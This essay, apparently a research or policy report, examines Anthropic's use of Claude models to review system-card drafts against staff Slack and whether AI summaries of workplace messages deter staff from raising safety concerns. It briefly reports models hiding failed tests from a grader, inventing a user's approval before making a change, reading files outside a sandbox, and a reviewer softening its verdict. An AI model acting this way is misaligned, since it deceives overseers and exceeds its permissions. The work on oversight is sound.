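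These reports show that informal observations can become published evidence, but we can learn little from them about concerns that staff keep to themselves, because Anthropic asks for this feedback and complaining about a new model is less risky than complaining about a colleague. The engineer in the example would be questioning another team's work, which Milliken and colleagues' interviews suggest is much harder to do.

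Automated monitoring of employees' sessions with the models can catch problems that users miss. In one case, Opus 4.8 planned to fill its transcript with clean output to push evidence of failed tests out of the part an automated grader could see. Because the monitoring examines what the model did, it doesn't depend on an employee noticing and mentioning a problem. User reports and monitoring can also support each other. Users of Mythos 5 reported that it sometimes imagined they had approved a risky action, and Anthropic's monitoring found a case in which it invented a user's message confirming a change to an experiment and then made the change.

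Anthropic also published casual reports for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, but the September card for Fable 5.1 includes none. Its section on pilot use covers only automated monitoring and the sandbox incident.

### What the comparison can miss

The reviews can reveal differences between what staff write to each other and what the company publishes, but these don't necessarily show what engineers have told their managers. A concern could appear in both the draft and Slack without having reached whoever approves the release. It could also be missing from the draft because managers already knew about it and decided to leave it out.

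The reviewer also could not find concerns that staff never wrote down. It may have missed private messages too, because Anthropic mentions access to channels but does not say that this included direct messages. The claim that the reviewer had access to the "vast majority" of the discussion is Anthropic's own estimate, and the missing part may not be a random sample.

The reviewer also assesses only the alignment section of the card, not the sections on biological weapons, cyberattacks or the protection of vulnerable users. In its first review for Sonnet 5, Mythos Preview flagged two regressions on Anthropic's messaging guidelines for suicidal users. It removed them after a short conversation with a human about the section's intended coverage, because Anthropic has historically treated the subject as outside the alignment assessment. Anthropic disclosed the removal in a caption.

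A draft and a Slack discussion can also share the same error. The September card, for example, reports that an outside partner, not Anthropic's own tests, discovered that Fable 5.1 had read files outside its sandbox. The partner then searched its records and found that the earlier Fable 5 had done the same thing on the same evaluation. A review of Anthropic's messages could not have found either incident until somebody told Anthropic. Anthropic wrote that such cases had made it more eager to understand what its tests will and will not catch.

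A concern raised by only one person is at a disadvantage in these reviews, even if it was posted on Slack. The published reviews tend to judge drafts by whether they cover the concerns that were most prominent inside the company. Mythos Preview checked the Opus 4.7 draft for the issues that got the most internal attention, and the Opus 4.8 review gives credit for disclosing the trend that "generated the most internal concern". In July, Mythos 5 praised the Opus 5 draft for covering the concerns that dominated internal discussion. That standard would not help surface an engineer's remark that got one reply. The reviewers may have found such remarks and told Anthropic privately, but no published review describes a concern as coming from one person.

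### Can Claude review Claude?

Every reviewer so far has belonged to the same model family as the model under assessment, which raises a worry about favouritism. Anthropic has tested for a version of this bias by asking models to grade transcripts and telling them that Claude wrote some of them. It reports that Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Opus 4.7 to grade those transcripts slightly more leniently. This implies that Mythos 5, which wrote the last two reviews, did not show the bias on this test. But grading a transcript is a different task from judging a company's report about a related model.

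Shared blind spots are harder to rule out because Claude models also help produce the evidence in the drafts. For the Mythos 5 assessment, tools based on Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 summarised several hundred thousand training transcripts and rated how concerning each summary was. Researchers then reviewed summaries and related transcripts. If Claude models tend to overlook a certain kind of deception, the tools could miss it, staff might never discuss it, and even a reviewer with no favouritism would find nothing wrong with the draft.

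Anthropic's answer to the June review gives some support to the objection. Mythos Preview had supplied a list of candidate concerns alongside the review, and Anthropic said the review's tone was slightly warmer than the list seemed to merit. The company did not publish the list. So the model had found concerns and then described the draft more kindly than they warranted, which resembles the softening it was supposed to detect. But Anthropic's staff noticed the difference because they had both texts.

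A model from another developer might miss different concerns than Claude does. Anthropic would have good reasons not to send its internal messages to a competitor, but it could run an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on its own servers. That model might be less capable and miss more concerns, but Anthropic could use both models and check any concern that only one of them listed. A person from outside the assessment team could also review the channels, though reading them would take a great deal of time.

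Anthropic also chooses the question, the channels and the limits on publication. It could word the request so that the model looks mainly for false statements, or leave out a channel where staff argue, though there is no sign that it did either. The prompt asks directly about omissions, and the company published almost the same wording each time. But outsiders must rely on Anthropic's account of what the model could read. Someone independent, such as the nonprofit evaluator METR, would have to choose or check the channels to settle this.

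The reviewers' criticisms look reasonable, and Anthropic mostly accepts them, which suggests good precision. But no one has published an independent count of the concerns the reviewers missed, so their recall is unknown. A review that raises three concerns could come from a reviewer that found three out of four or three out of thirty. The six favourable verdicts don't help much either, because they could mean that the drafts were fair or that the reviewer approves of everything.

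Anthropic could estimate recall with a variant of the planted-concern test. Staff would delete or soften known concerns in copies of an old draft, then check which changes the reviewer notices. The concerns should range from ones that staff discussed heavily in a channel for days to ones that a single person mentioned once.

The best reply to these objections is that Anthropic prints the reviews. Without them, readers would have had little reason to suspect that staff had assembled the Opus 4.7 assessment under time pressure, or that there were two more observations behind the September incident. Printed criticisms also give readers something to look for in the next card, as happened with multi-agent behaviour. Anthropic prints the reviews verbatim, but it does not publish everything. The Sonnet 5 review is a revised version, and the list of candidate concerns from June remains private. Anthropic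 could also decide not to print an unfavourable review, though it has not yet had to make that choice.

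## How staff change what they write and report when they know AI is reading

Anthropic's staff know that Claude may read their Slack channels before a release. They evidently talk about it, because Anthropic has had to tell the reviewing model to avoid what they write about earlier reviews. The published reviews give no figures on whether staff now write less or choose their words differently. Most of the evidence on this question, which is the fourth premise, comes from other kinds of surveillance.

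### Wikipedia after the 2013 disclosures

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA), showing that the agency was collecting phone records and online communications. Many internet users learned at about the same time that the government might be watching them. If surveillance has a chilling effect, their behaviour should have changed soon afterwards.

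In a 2016 article for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Jonathon Penney looked for such a change on Wikipedia. Penney counted monthly views of 48 English-language articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, from January 2012 to August 2014. The subjects came from a list of terrorism keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. The articles' combined views fell 19% after the disclosures, from about 2.78 million a month to 2.25 million.

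Averages can hide a decline that had already begun, so Penney also fitted one trend line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after. These showed an immediate drop in views of over 30%. The article on Hamas distorted the result, because two wars in Gaza had sent huge numbers of readers to it. Without that article, the drop was just under 25%, and the trend went from a gain of about 41,000 views a month to a loss of 26,000.

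Some of the drop had nothing to do with terrorism, since traffic to all of English Wikipedia fell by about 15% that month. Subtracting this leaves roughly ten percentage points that the disclosures might explain. Penney also examined articles that readers had little reason to avoid, on security agencies, infrastructure and popular subjects such as *Breaking Bad*, and found no statistically significant drop in any group after removing outliers and background trends.

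Penney later presented the analysis in a lawsuit that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, brought against the NSA. The US Justice Department asked a statistician, Alan Salzberg, to respond. In *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, Salzberg (2019) points out that views peaked in April 2013 and were already falling in May, before the first news story. The Boston Marathon bombing that April may have sent people to articles about terrorism. Because Penney's model assumes a single change in June, it would attribute an earlier decline to the disclosures. Salzberg adds that the comparison articles already followed a different pattern before June, and that views through 2018 show no long-term fall.

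The timing objection weakens the estimate of a sudden drop more than the comparison of averages, since one busy month barely changes a 17-month average. But the general fall in Wikipedia traffic could account for much of the difference in averages. Other studies that Penney reviews found smaller or briefer effects. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a 5% reduction in Google searches for sensitive terms, and Sören Preibusch found that the precautions people took after the disclosures "faded quickly". The disclosures probably made some people more careful, perhaps by 5% to 10%, but it is doubtful that this lasted.

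### Disagreeing while someone watches

Reading an article is private, whereas the engineer in the example has to share a doubt with other people. An experiment by the communication researcher Stoycheff is closer to the engineer's situation. In January 2015, 255 US adults saw a fictional Facebook post about American airstrikes on the Islamic State group and rated how likely they were to comment on it, share it, like it or write their own post. Nearly half had first read several reminders that the NSA monitors people online. Participants also gave their own opinion of the airstrikes and guessed what most Americans thought.

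The effect of reminders of surveillance on participants' willingness to speak depended on whether they thought the surveillance was justified, and the reminders did not reduce willingness overall. According to Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*, those who supported the surveillance spoke out more when they believed the majority agreed with them and less when they believed they were in the minority. People who merely tolerated it showed the same pattern less strongly. Together, the two groups made up most of the sample.

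The engineer's doubt became a minority view once the colleague replied that the versions were probably close enough. If Stoycheff's result carried over to the workplace, some staff who approve of the tool might also stop voicing disagreement in messages it reads. A company could then find in a survey that most employees don't mind the tool, and still miss the doubts it wanted to hear.

One experiment is limited evidence for this. The participants reported what they would do about an imaginary post, and the finding depends on a combination of three variables in a small sample, a kind of result that can easily arise by chance. Stoycheff also could not assign people their opinions of surveillance, so supporters may have differed from opponents in some other way that explains the result.

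People also hesitate to disagree at work when no employer is watching. In a Pew Research Center survey, Americans who thought their coworkers agreed with them about the Snowden affair were roughly three times as likely to say they would discuss it at work. Some of the silence that staff blame on a monitoring tool may therefore come from reluctance to disagree with colleagues in the channel.

### How an employer differs from a government

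An employer's monitoring could deter people more than the NSA's did, because an employer already knows who wrote each message and decides on that person's pay and promotion. Milliken and colleagues' respondents feared this kind of consequence when they kept quiet. Someone who avoids a Wikipedia article fears a more remote danger, since the government would have to notice one reader among millions and then decide that reading an encyclopedia was suspicious.

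Unlike the Snowden documents, however, monitoring at work is not a shock. Brinson, Amini and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Performance Monitoring*, cite an estimate that nearly 80% of US employers monitor their staff electronically in some way. Many employees already assume that company email isn't private. An AI summary makes it more likely that somebody in authority will learn what they wrote, but they may have been careful about what they write for years.

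Employees also have to write to do their jobs. A Wikipedia reader can skip an article on dirty bombs without consequence, but an engineer who stopped posting about tests would soon have trouble running any. Sharing doubts is optional, though, so the engineer can post the results and answer questions about them but leave out the remark about the version number. Concerns could therefore disappear while the number of messages stayed the same, and a company that tracked only that number would not detect the chilling effect.

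Who reads the data also matters. *Article published* (2025), a notice from the University of Erlangen–Nuremberg (FAU), describes a study in which 886 people responded to scenarios about monitoring systems. When managers had access to the data, participants felt that the system invaded their privacy more, were more anxious about evaluation and were less willing to accept it. AI summaries written for managers also give them access to information from staff communication.

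### What monitoring does to workers

The largest body of evidence on workplace monitoring concerns performance and stress. In 2022 the management researcher Daniel Ravid and colleagues published a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, of more than 23,000 people in laboratories, call centres, offices and police patrols. According to Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*, the meta-analysis found no correlation between monitoring and performance, but monitoring of any kind, subtle or obvious, tended to increase stress.

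The psychologist Cornelius König reached a similar conclusion about performance in a 2025 review. He thinks workers improve briefly and then go back to their routines because "they become habituated", and cites growing evidence that even police body cameras make little difference to behaviour in the long run. Habituation would help the fourth premise, because staff may also get used to a summary tool and write as they did before.

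Those results concern how hard and how well people work. The best evidence on what they hide comes from a mobile-phone factory in southern China. For a study published in 2012, Bernstein had three students take jobs on the assembly lines without telling the line leaders who they were. The students learned from their coworkers a "ton of little tricks" that made production faster or safer, and learned to stop using them whenever a manager or customer came near. Operators explained the tricks freely to each other, but the suggestion box on every line stayed empty.

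Operators hid their tricks for reasons similar to those for withholding a doubt. They said that managers had set rules without knowing how the work was done, and that explaining a trick took time and might get them into trouble. One said "management sees what they want to see". A longtime employee complained that managers asked for proof of an idea's value that workers had no way to produce: "we can't make a case for our findings".

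Bernstein then returned with two more students and hung curtains around two randomly chosen lines, which gave four of the factory's 32 line-and-shift combinations some privacy for five months. Their output rose 11%, from about 216 defect-free devices an hour to 240, while output on the other lines stayed at around 218. The estimated gain was 15 to 25 devices an hour in more detailed statistical models. Operators attributed the gain about equally to fixing small problems as they arose, trying out ideas before explaining them to management, and avoiding interruptions.

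The second of those explanations fits the engineer's case well, although the study covered only two production lines and a better way to apply stickers is not a safety concern. Privacy gave workers time to find out whether an idea was any good before they had to defend it. The engineer tells a colleague first for the same reason, and might have gone to the manager after looking into it. A tool that relays the remark within the hour takes away that time, and an engineer who dislikes being asked about a half-formed doubt may stop sharing such doubts.

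A monitored chat should be worse than the factory because the monitoring is constant. Managers in the factory wore distinctive colours, and operators could see them coming from far away, so the operators needed to hide their methods only for a few minutes. In the chat, software reads every message, so staff who want to hide something have to do so all the time.

### The missing study

Few researchers have asked directly whether monitored staff raise fewer concerns. The closest recent evidence is *Big brother is watching you* (Kensbock and Stöckmann, 2021), a survey of 100 employees in industries that digital technology was disrupting. Employees who responded to the change by wanting to learn were more willing to speak up with suggestions. The paper reports that employees who felt the change brought more surveillance were less likely to respond this way, and therefore less likely to speak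 up.

The result is consistent with surveillance making employees speak up less, but it doesn't establish causation. Employees who distrust their company may both notice more surveillance and say less. In the survey, "speaking up" also meant making constructive suggestions, which is easier than saying that another team tested the wrong model.

Surveys of how employees feel about monitoring are easier to find than evidence of how it changes what they write. The AI Now Institute cites a 2023 survey in which over 56% of employees felt anxious about being watched and 43% called it a violation of trust. The institute's executive director, Amba Kak, told CNBC that message monitoring "results in a chilling effect on what people are saying in the workplace". Neither her informed opinion nor the survey measures what people stopped saying.

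No study has turned up that compares what staff write or report before and after a company introduces AI summaries. The rest of this section is therefore inferred from evidence on other kinds of surveillance.

A large company could run the study itself by introducing the tool to some randomly chosen teams several months before the others and telling everyone on the early teams exactly what it does. It would then compare how many concerns each group reports to managers, what share of messages moves from open channels to private ones, and what people say in an anonymous survey about doubts they kept to themselves. The dispute over Wikipedia suggests two precautions. The company should record several months of figures before the launch, so that nobody mistakes an existing decline for an effect of the tool, and compare the groups over the same dates, so that a frightening news story or a round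 of layoffs affects both.

### Silence, softer words and private conversations

The simplest response is to write nothing. An engineer notices that a release file contains last week's results, but doesn't mention it because the message might appear in the manager's weekly digest. The people with the most to lose will go quiet first, and the concerns most likely to annoy someone will be the first left out. The digest would then contain fewer concerns than it did in the month the tool arrived, and a manager could easily mistake this for an improvement in safety.

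The engineer might also write the remark in weaker or less direct words, so that "These are the wrong results" becomes "might be worth double-checking the file at some point". Friends may develop a code, such as a joke about "testing the classics", whose meaning a colleague understands and the author can deny. A capable language model might understand the joke too, but a manager who received it in a summary would have trouble acting on it.

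People change visible behaviour to look better, even when this makes their work worse. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment in which workers could follow advice from an AI system. When an evaluator could see how often they followed it, they relied on it less and performed worse. In a follow-up questionnaire, workers said that confidence in their own judgment was the most important trait to signal in AI-assisted work. The experiment was not about chat, but people raising a safety doubt usually start by admitting they aren't sure. Someone who wants to look confident would cut that admission first, even though it accurately describes the evidence.

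The engineer could also make the same remark where the company's software wouldn't capture it, such as on a phone call, in the kitchen or in a messaging app on a personal phone. I found no study of how often staff do this in response to AI summaries. But *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), which uses workers' Reddit posts to describe how they understand and resist surveillance, notes that monitoring spread to well-paid creative and technical jobs during the pandemic. Employees in those jobs can easily arrange unrecorded conversations.

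Moving a concern to a private conversation harms safety less than silence does, because the colleague still hears it and may take it seriously. But nobody else in the channel will see it, including a third engineer who knew that the newer version had different safety training, and investigators will find no record of it later. A company could press staff to keep these conversations in open channels, but the most worried people might then conclude that only an unlogged meeting is safe.

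### Writing for the machine

Once staff know that a model summarises their channel, some of them will write with the summary in mind. Something similar happened at the factory, where a whiteboard in front of each line showed the hourly target and the number of devices completed. One of Bernstein's students noticed that the numbers were always perfect. The man who supplied the figures wrote down 240 each hour without looking at the screen that showed the real count. An operator explained that managers would come over and complain if the number completed differed from the target. The line did meet its quota by the end of the day, so the false figures concealed only the variation from hour to hour.

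A team under pressure to release a model could do something similar by posting regular updates, perhaps sincerely, such as "safety tests complete, no blockers". A summary tool that favours clear statements and decisions would pick up these updates, and the engineer's question about the version number would look weaker beside them.

Scientific American describes a 2020 study in which electronically monitored truck drivers became less likely to exceed the legal limit on driving hours, which is meant to prevent crashes, but more likely to crash. If a company counted the safety concerns in each team's messages and treated a low count as a sign of good work, managers would have a reason to keep the count low, and the easiest way would be to discourage staff from writing concerns down.

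Staff who write with the AI in mind can also trigger more alerts. An engineer who wants a faster computer may describe the old one as a safety risk, because the vice-president sees safety risks but not equipment requests. Such messages are easy to write, and each one lowers the share of alerts that are real.

### Leaving the report to the tool

Silence and softened wording reduce what the tool can find. The tool may also cause the company to miss concerns that staff would have escalated without it. Suppose the engineer was going to tell the manager about the mislabelled test, but now posts the remark in the channel and assumes that the summary will include it. If the ranking models skip the remark, the manager won't hear about the test.

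The nearest evidence comes by analogy from an experiment on electronic surveillance. Chase Thiel and colleagues gave 200 US employees a series of tasks, told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance, and then gave everyone a chance to cheat. Those who thought they were being watched cheated more. The researchers concluded that monitoring makes people feel "less responsible for their own conduct" (quoted in Fortune, 2022) and shift responsibility to whoever oversees the surveillance. *Surveillance In The Workplace Can Be Counterproductive, Study Shows* (Tech Newsday, 2022) adds that a sense of fair treatment can reduce the effect.

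Cheating on a task and failing to report a hazard both involve the thought that somebody else is now in charge of catching problems, though the engineer who relies on the tool means no harm. Economists have proposed a related idea, that monitoring can crowd out people's intrinsic motivation, and *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026) traces it to a 1993 proposal by Bruno Frey. David Dickinson and Marie-Claire Villeval later tested the idea and found that monitoring reduced effort once it passed a threshold. Nobody pays the engineer to worry about another team's test, so the report depends on this kind of motivation.

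Herbert Simon's observation about subordinates suggests the opposite, since an engineer who expects the remark to appear in the digest may hurry to explain it in person. Which happens probably depends on whether the concern would embarrass the engineer if it arrived without an explanation. Engineers would look worse for hiding their own mistake than for leaving another team's to the software, so they seem more likely to rely on the tool when the mistake is another team's, as in the example.

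A company could limit this reliance by telling staff what the tool missed. If the engineer saw a note that this week's summary to the manager left out the thread, it would correct the mistaken assumption. Telling staff that a channel post never counts as a report would also help, though people are more likely to forget an instruction than to ignore a note beside their own message.

### Why some staff may accept the tool, or write more

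Employees object to some kinds of monitoring more than others. The Institute for Public Relations summarises a 2022 survey in which Jessica Vitak and Michael Zimmer showed 645 US adults descriptions of monitoring practices that varied in what the employer collected, why, for how long and who could see it. People found monitoring less appropriate when its purpose was unclear, when it had no stated end, when the data were sensitive or unrelated to work, and when coworkers of similar rank could see the results. The institute lists tracking work communication among the practices employees consider justified.

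A tool that reads only work channels, looks only for safety concerns and stops after a stated period would meet most of these conditions, while one that a chief executive uses to ask what employees are upset about would meet fewer. Ravid's meta-analysis similarly found that workers who clearly understood how their employer monitored them and used the data had a greater sense of fairness and more job satisfaction than those who received little explanation.

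Staff's trust in their employer may matter more than the tool's design. In Brinson and colleagues' survey of 633 people, trust in the employer correlated strongly with a favourable attitude to monitoring, and this outweighed resentment over privacy. The survey covered keyboard and camera monitoring, which most people would find more intrusive than a summary of work messages. A trusted employer can introduce the tool with little resistance, but it probably has fewer hidden problems to find, because the companies with the most unreported concerns are often those whose staff trust them least.

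Staff's experience of how managers use the data also affects what they write. *Surveilling Employees Erodes Trust* (Thiel, McClean and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies in which employees performed worse and broke more rules when supervisors used monitoring to control them, and contrasts this with using it to give feedback that helps people develop. Staff will quickly learn how their own managers use it. If the first engineer whose remark appears in a summary is thanked and the test is corrected, others may keep writing. A reprimand would discourage them, whatever the company's policy promised.

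Monitoring has also clearly helped in some cases. Scientific American reports that an Australian mining company reduced fatigue-related accidents to almost zero with headbands that track brainwaves, which are more invasive than any chat summary. The headbands had an obvious purpose, and they protected the workers who wore them. Safety concerns at an AI company often involve risks to customers or the public, so staff have less to gain personally when those concerns are discovered.

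These studies measure acceptance, performance or accidents, but none measures whether people keep writing about their doubts. Acceptance still matters, because an employee who resents a tool is unlikely to confide in a channel it reads. But Stoycheff's findings suggest that someone can approve of surveillance and still keep a minority view quiet.

Some staff might write more if they know AI is reading, especially those who now keep quiet because they expect nothing to change. An employee whose supervisor ignores every warning might start posting them in an open channel once a safety team two levels up receives a summary of it. *Employee Voice in Digital Service Platform Environments* notes that employees are more likely to speak up when they believe that others value their opinions and when the workplace supports them. The tool gives no such support unless someone replies, and an employee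 who has written for the summary three times without an answer will conclude that the safety team is no more responsive than the supervisor.

### Gains and losses per 100 concerns

A hypothetical example shows how these responses combine. Suppose staff at a company have 100 safety concerns in a year and escalate 40. They write half of the other 60 somewhere the tool can read, and the tool finds 60% of those 30. Leaders then hear about 18 concerns they would otherwise have missed. The table shows how that number changes if staff change their behaviour.

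| Situation | Escalated by staff | Found by the tool | Total that reach leaders | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 40 | 0 | 40 | |
| Tool, and staff write as before | 40 | 18 | 58 | +18 |
| Tool, and staff write half as many concerns | 40 | 9 | 49 | +9 |
| The same, and staff stop escalating a quarter of the 40 | 30 | 9 | 39 | −1 |

The last row assumes the tool misses all ten concerns that staff no longer escalate. In that case, the company hears about one fewer concern than before, despite paying for the software and annoying its employees.

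These numbers don't come from a real company, but the calculation shows which of them matter most. Staff escalate 40 concerns and the tool finds 18, so a 10% fall in escalation loses four concerns, while a 10% fall in writing loses about two. If staff wrote as much as before, the tool would do net harm only if they stopped escalating more than 45% of what they now report. If they wrote half as much, that threshold would fall to 22.5%.

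Judging by the research on chilling effects, written concerns would also fall by much less than half. If the disclosures about the NSA reduced sensitive reading by 5% to 10%, a similar reduction in writing would leave the tool with a gain of 16 or 17. The comparison is loose because an employer can do more to the engineer than the NSA was likely to do to a Wikipedia reader. The average could also understate the loss, because the few concerns that people stop writing down may be the most serious.

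Assuming the tool misses all ten unescalated concerns is also pessimistic, because people who leave a concern to the tool have presumably written it where they think the tool will read it. If the tool also found 60% of those ten, it would recover six, and the company would learn of five more concerns than it did before using the tool. The gain would be larger if some people followed Simon's pattern and reported their concerns before they appeared in the summary.

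But a concern that surfaces in a summary is worth less than one an employee raises in person, because the employee can point to the file, answer questions and object if the manager dismisses the problem. Suppose each surfaced concern is worth half as much as an escalated one. Even with the six recovered concerns, the company in the last row would then have 30 reports and 15 surfaced concerns, together worth 37.5 reports, which is less than the 40 it had without the tool.

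The sum also leaves out the loss to coworkers, who no longer see the 15 concerns that staff have stopped writing down.

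## Who receives the summary and what they do with it

Suppose the engineer's remark about the mislabelled test appears in the manager's weekly digest as one sentence: "An engineer thinks the safety results in the release file are for last week's model, but a colleague thinks the versions are close enough." The fifth premise holds if the manager opens the file, sees the mismatch and orders a new test. But managers have often ignored clearer warnings from people whose job was to give them.

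### When managers ignore a warning

Information systems researchers Mark Keil and Daniel Robey interviewed auditors who had warned companies about failing software projects. Managers carried on as if they had heard nothing, and in the worst cases the company fired the auditor. Keil and Robey named this the deaf effect, according to *Does the Organization Power through Top Management Support help Internal Auditors*, a later experiment on the same problem. The term doesn't cover a manager who checks a warning, finds it mistaken and continues the project.

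One experiment comes close to the engineer's case. In *A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response*, Cuellar (2007) asked 105 undergraduates to play a project leader who has just received a report of serious problems. They could put the system into use, as management wanted, or hold it for more testing. Cuellar varied whether the reporter was credible and whether reporting problems was part of the reporter's job. Both affected how relevant the warning seemed, and students who thought it relevant were more willing to hold the system back.

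Credibility also mattered in related experiments. In *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (2006), the reporter's credibility and gender both influenced how relevant a warning seemed. In *The role of a bad news reporter in information technology project escalation* (2014), people ignored bad news from someone who lacked credibility or whose role did not include reporting it. Men saw less risk than women and were more likely to ignore the warning.

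By this standard the engineer is a poor messenger, because another team ran the test and nobody asked the engineer to check it. The manager might take the same remark more seriously from an auditor, even if the auditor knew less about the model.

In two experiments, Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur (2016, *Collaborative Partner or Opponent*) found that decision-makers took a warning more seriously when they saw the messenger as a partner. This effect was larger when they felt in control of the project and smaller when the choice was described in terms of losses. Safety warnings are usually about losses, such as a delay or an accident, so seeing the messenger as a partner may make less difference to how seriously they are taken.

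*Does the Organization Power through Top Management Support help Internal Auditors* tested whether support from top management could make up for a bad relationship with an internal auditor. The study used answers from 78 accounting students in Belgium, who imagined running a software project at an insurance company. The project stood to earn 60 million euros if the company was first to market, but an internal auditor advised them to change course. Some students read that the auditor was a trusted partner, others that he had a history of embarrassing project owners. This difference explained about 16% of the variation in their willingness to continue, more than their gender, work experience and appetite for risk combined.

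Strong support from the executive board made no difference on average. It helped Mr Johnson when students saw him as an opponent, but it seemed to make them less receptive when they saw him as a partner. The second result is weak evidence because it comes from a small group of students who averaged about three months' work experience. If this pattern holds for managers, an order to follow up every alert could make them more receptive to a tool they distrust but less receptive to one they had found helpful.

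### A warning from software

The messengers in these experiments were people, so the results apply to AI summaries only by analogy. A tool that the company introduced to look for unresolved safety doubts would have the right role, but a general digest would not, and the manager might read a doubt mentioned there as office news.

In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people gave more weight to the same numerical advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. Experienced national security forecasters were an exception, and discounting the advice made them less accurate. But in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became reluctant to use it, even if they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. Both studies predate current language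 models and involve forecasts, which are easier to score than safety doubts. Still, the manager in the example is experienced and will see the tool's mistakes every week, so any early trust in it may not last.

A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors in hospitals overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of these decisions were reasonable because the alert did not apply to the patient. But doctors who get used to dismissing alerts may also dismiss an important one, a problem called alert fatigue.

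When most alerts are false, a manager who stops checking them after two weeks is reasonably guessing that each new one is false too, but would still miss the mislabelled test. A deaf-effect experiment can't capture this because its participants receive one serious warning and no false ones.

A determined colleague can also raise an ignored warning again. Nuijten, Keil and colleagues (2019), in *Partners or opponents*, studied what internal auditors did after managers ignored them. Some of their actions fitted an inspector's role and others a consultant's, and these actions affected their later relationship with the manager. A weekly digest, by contrast, covers only that week's messages, so an ignored warning may not appear again. A better design would keep the warning open until someone recorded what they had checked.

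An AI warning probably gets less attention than one from a trusted auditor, but it might get more than a remark from an engineer outside the responsible team. A company could test this in a training exercise by sending managers invented warnings with identical wording and evidence, half attributed to an auditor and half to the AI tool. It would then count how many managers open the release file, which would reveal much more than asking them whether they trust AI.

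### Choosing the reader

The experiments paired one auditor with one project owner. They don't show whether a chief executive or a board would respond better, so the comparison below is based on what each recipient can know and do.

| Recipient | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Line manager | Knows the project and can check the file the same day | May have caused the problem, and influences the engineer's pay |
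| Chief executive | Can overrule any manager | Has little time for details and may be keenest to release |
| Safety or compliance team | Has the job of checking warnings and can compare teams | May lack the power to stop a release, and staff may see it as the police |
| Board | Can overrule the chief executive | Meets rarely and depends on what executives send it |
| All staff | Somebody may know the answer, and no single manager can bury the concern | Exposes the engineer, and a false alarm spreads quickly |

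A safety team is the strongest candidate to receive the summary, because the experiments suggest that people take warnings more seriously from someone whose role is to give them. The team can check the evidence first and then approach the manager under its own name. It would need enough technical knowledge to tell a mismatched test from a harmless difference in file names. It would also need a way to delay the release, since otherwise the manager could ignore its warnings too.

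The line manager is the recipient who can act fastest and is often the best one, but a sentence in the digest can do good or harm depending on what that manager did earlier. If the manager knew nothing about the old results, the sentence is useful news, the manager asks for a new test, and the engineer may be thanked.

Now suppose the manager had told the testers to reuse last week's results because a new test would delay the release by four days. This manager already knows about the test and learns from the digest only that an engineer has noticed. Without the digest, the manager might never have read the thread. Now the manager can post a reassuring reply, ask the engineer to discuss it by phone, or move the engineer to other work before anyone on the safety team hears about it.

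The software can't distinguish the two managers if the instruction to reuse the results was spoken. Sometimes the conflict is obvious: *AI is learning to detect bullying bosses. Should you trust it?* (Dunham, 2026) describes tools marketed as catching toxic managers before human resources hears a complaint, and nobody would send those alerts to the manager in question. But a mislabelled test looks like an innocent mistake, so a company would need a rule that doesn't depend on guessing who is at fault.

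One such rule is to send each safety item to the manager and the safety team at the same time, and to tell the manager which file it came from but not which engineer. The manager can still fix an honest mistake quickly, but can't keep it from the safety team. However, the manager may start to see the tool as an opponent that reports on the team, and the engineer may be easy to identify anyway. Even so, sending the item to both is safer than sending it only to someone who could be responsible for the problem.

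### Searching for people as well as problems

A tool that can find all messages expressing doubts about a safety test can also list everyone who has criticised the release, because each message has an author. This takes only a small change to the wording of the request. A company may introduce the tool for safety and discover this second use later.

Anthropic's *Smart reports, surveys, and pooled group budgets for Claude Enterprise* (2026) shows how a vendor can try to prevent this. It announced smart reports, which became generally available on 28 October and analyse employees' sessions with Claude, not the messages they send each other. The reports group the work into themes and show what it cost and where it ran into trouble. A customer can let team leads run reports on their own groups. Anthropic says the reports aren't for evaluating individuals or making employment decisions.

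Some of the limits are technical. According to Anthropic's *Get started with smart reports*, individual sessions appear under the label "User" by default. A customer can allow viewers to reveal names, and the software logs each time they do. Nobody can ask a custom question about whistleblower reports, harassment complaints, union activity or feelings about a named person. If Claude identifies a session as involving one of these subjects, the report counts it in totals but doesn't summarize it. Customers can't turn these restrictions off.

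These limits protect the engineer but reduce safety somewhat. If the engineer asks Claude for help writing a whistleblower report about the test, the manager should see no summary of that session. If the engineer only asks whether a week's difference between versions matters, Claude may treat the session as ordinary work and summarise it for the manager. The protection depends on how Claude classifies the conversation, which employees can't be sure of in advance.

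Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Debuts Tool for Your Boss to Spy on Your Claude Chats*, doubts that the anonymity will hold, and points out that people used ordinary language models to identify participants in an earlier set of supposedly anonymous Anthropic data. The doubt is reasonable for small teams, where a date and a task description could identify someone. The log of revealed names helps only if someone other than the viewer checks it. Still, Wilkins criticizes what managers could do and gives no case of a manager misusing a report.

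Commercial message scanning also separates group results from individual names. Jeff Schumann, then chief executive of the message-scanning firm Aware, told CNBC in 2024 that its analytics tool could not flag individual employees by name. A separate tool could name them for extreme threats or other risky behaviour that the employer had defined in advance. An employee would therefore need to know the employer's definitions to judge the risk of writing something critical.

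In July 2026, 26 anonymous employees sued Meta over their selection for layoffs. Fortune (2026) reports that all had taken protected leave and had requested or received accommodation for a disability. They allege that Meta's AI systems scored productivity without allowing for time away. Euronext reports that one score allegedly drew on keystrokes, screen content, emails and browser history, and also mentions a "second brain" tool that tracked workers' communications and documents.

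The employees also say Meta gave little warning. The Next Web's *Meta sued by 26 employees who say its AI systems targeted workers* (2026) reports their claim that an engineer, not a senior leader, announced the monitoring in an internal post that few people would notice. At least some teams were not asked for consent. According to the complaint, Meta used the data to build AI tools.

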